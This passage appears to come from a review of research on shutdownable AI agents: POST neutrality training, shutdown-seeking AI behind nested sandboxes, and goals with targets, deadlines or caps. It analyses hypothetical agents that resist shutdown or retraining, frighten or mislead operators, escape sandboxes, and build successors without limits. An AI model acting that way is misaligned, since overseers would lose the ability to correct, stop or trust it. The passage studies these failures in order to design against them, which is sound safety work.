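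The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, dated 7 October 2026, replaces earlier language-model results that partly reflected the order in which the options appeared. Its neutrality score is 1 when a model splits its choices evenly between two running times and 0 when it always chooses the same one. The four retrained language models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. They almost always did the best work available for the running time they chose. In tests like the legal summary, the share of answers in which models gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower after the new training than after ordinary training. When the benefit of interfering was small, the reduction was 17 to 27 points.

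These results are encouraging, but the models were answering questions about hypothetical shutdowns. One commenter on an earlier version of Thornley's proposal doubted that such preferences would generalise reliably from training, and argued that a method that could ensure reliable generalisation could be used to instil honesty instead.

Thorstad's main objection is the loss of performance. When the example agent can choose its own running time, it picks at random between gains of 10 and 21 and averages 15.5. If the longer run were worth 1,010, it would average only 510. With an improvement objective, this loss could grow without limit.

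Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected score would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer runs. Less usefulness is lost if the operators choose the running time, since an agent that they let run for both periods still earns its 21 points. However, it would not pay for backup power or save part of its computing budget to keep itself running, even if its operators wanted it to. Operators would also need to make sure that the agent always had to give something up to interfere with shutdown, because neutrality only rules out interference that requires such a sacrifice.

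Thornley considers whether an agent would rewrite itself to remove POST. Suppose the agent starts with a two-period run worth 21. It has no preference between that and a one-period run worth 10, so it might swap. It might then swap again for a two-period run worth 20, and end up a point worse off than it began. To avoid this, it could adopt a preference between runs of different lengths, but that might again give it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, in this case by never accepting 20 after giving up 21.

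This is a good answer to that threat, but he sets aside the wider requirement that an agent remain correctable as it modifies itself and creates new agents. For example, a neutral agent builds a successor without POST if that successor gains 50 points at every running time and one with POST gains 49.

### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. They want to make shutdown hard to reach so that the AI doesn't shut down at the first chance, as the suicidal agent of Martin and colleagues would. For example, the designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with cryptographic codes, and offer to open it once the AI has completed enough tasks. An AI that cannot hack the safe does the tasks to get it opened, but if it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

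In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops the idea by placing the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with the shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Every ability that worries the designers should offer an easy way out of the inner sandbox. If they fear unrestricted internet access, they can set up a website that triggers shutdown when the AI visits it. If they fear manipulation, they can set puzzles about what people believe and want. Solving these should be easier than manipulating the staff. While the AI cannot get out, it pursues a secondary objective.

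Suppose shutdown is worth 1,000 points to the example agent and progress is its secondary objective. An escape attempt takes up the next period, so the agent loses 10 points if it fails. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 1%. Conitzer accepts that an AI might waste time on escape attempts, but expects that designers can get it to give up soon and work. He suggests puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves, which would also reduce the risk that people come to depend on an AI that suddenly shuts down years later.

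This proposal changes the most when applied to an improving agent. Growth makes shutdown easier to reach, whereas in the earlier examples it gave the agent a reason to stay on. But operators give up all the useful work that an agent above the escape threshold could have done.

Conitzer's informal theorem states that developers will never create a dangerous AI if four conditions hold for every dangerous level of ability:

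- A lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

Self-improvement makes the second condition doubtful. Suppose an agent can escape at a score of 130 and becomes dangerous at 150. If it improves by 10 points at a time, it reaches the button before it becomes dangerous. If a single rewrite takes it from 120 to 160, it becomes dangerous before anyone has tested a version in between. The last condition depends on people, and Conitzer worries that after each shutdown they would strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on, which would defeat the purpose of the safety valve.

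An agent that wants to shut down may try to make people shut it down. Suppose each week of delay reduces the value of shutdown by 10%. Working honestly gives the agent a 95% chance of being shut down after four weeks, while frightening the operators gives it an 80% chance of being shut down immediately, so frightening them has the higher expected value.

| Course of action | Value to the agent, if immediate shutdown is worth 1 |
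|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.62 |
| Frighten the operators, who shut it down at once | 0.80 |
| Frighten the operators, who make it wait ten weeks | 0.28 |

The third row is a version of what Goldstein and Robinson call a slow shutdown. The operators immediately cut the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, but delay the full shutdown. This should deter an agent that predicts the response correctly and believes the operators will follow through. However, it doesn't undo the harm from a first attempt, and an agent powerful enough to cause a real emergency might force them to shut it down completely. Goldstein and Robinson argue that such failures would teach designers to build better environments. That argument is reasonable for an agent that produces disturbing pictures to annoy its operators, but less so for one that can attack a hospital.

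The exact wording of the goal also matters. Conitzer notes that an AI whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, while one whose only goal is to shut down might use a more destructive method. He suggests giving the AI the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

The agent would probably keep its shutdown goal when modifying itself, because removing the goal would make shutdown less likely. But for the same reason, the agent may resist people who try to remove the goal, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge. Operators could then stop the system but might not be able to retrain it.

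A shutdown-seeking AI may not pass its goal on to its successors. An agent whose operators promise to shut it down after 50 points of progress could build an ordinary improvement-seeking successor to earn them. Goldstein and Robinson reply that a shutdown-seeking AI would worry about unsafe successors just as people do, and would probably make them shutdown-seeking too. That would hold while a successor could interfere with the parent's own shutdown, but the parent has little reason to care what the successor does after that shutdown.

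### Goals with an end

The simplest proposal is to give the improvement objective a limit. The table applies three kinds of limit to the example agent.

| Limit | Cost to the agent of stopping now | When it has nothing more to gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Not within the two periods |
| Target: 10 points for reaching a score of 110 | 10 | When it is certain that it has reached 110 |
| Deadline: only the next period's progress counts | 10 | At the end of the next period |
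| Cap: total reward cannot exceed 15 | 15 | When its score reaches 115 |

In each case the agent still has a reason to resist shutdown before it reaches the limit. This may be acceptable when operators can wait, but the limit doesn't help if an emergency arises before then.

An agent that has probably reached its target can still gain a little by making sure. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, asking for exactly a thousand paperclips, instead of at least a thousand, removes the reason to make spares, but the AI might still count them over and over. A small penalty for further work could stop the repeated checking. If the example agent is 99.9% sure that it has reached 110, removing the remaining doubt is worth only 0.01 points, so it would not check again if doing so lost it 0.02 points. The penalty would have to apply to every way of checking, including ones the designers had not thought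 of.

Deadlines avoid most of this problem, though Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI unsure of the time might still act to protect its result. However, the agent won't start projects whose benefits come later. For example, it would reject a project that lowered its score for five periods before raising it permanently.

A cap on reward also makes some corrections easier. An agent that has reached a score of 121 still earns the maximum reward of 15 if its operators restore a version that scores 115, so it has no reason to resist that rollback. Restoring a version that scores 110 would reduce its reward by 5. Operators could therefore undo some changes without opposition. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to improve beyond the cap, though it might still build up a larger margin to protect itself against future losses.

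Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that combines a deadline with physical isolation. It works in episodes and maximizes only its reward in the current one. A human operator sits with it in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent therefore has no incentive to use the operator to influence the outside world, because any resulting reward would come after the episode ended.

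If the example agent can either earn 10 points now or earn 2 and secure computing power worth 100 points in the next episode, it takes the 10. Unlike an agent with a longer view, it also has no reason to answer questions wrongly at the end of an episode to lower the baseline for the next. But it may still try to mislead the operator into giving it a higher score, or persuade them not to leave early. It can be useful only for work that one person can judge from inside the room within one episode.

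These limits do not automatically pass to successors either. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of reaching its target alone and a 99% chance if it builds a successor without limits. The agent builds the successor, because its objective gives no weight to what happens after it reaches the target. A deadline prevents this only if building a useful successor takes longer than the time left. Isolation helps more, since an agent in a sealed room has fewer places to put a successor.

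People can also undo a limit by starting a new episode whenever one ends and giving each agent the previous agent's work. Improvement may then continue even though every agent stops on time. A program that keeps the versions with the best results over many episodes could even favour agents that plan beyond their own episode. Control then depends on whether the people running the episodes are willing to stop starting new ones.
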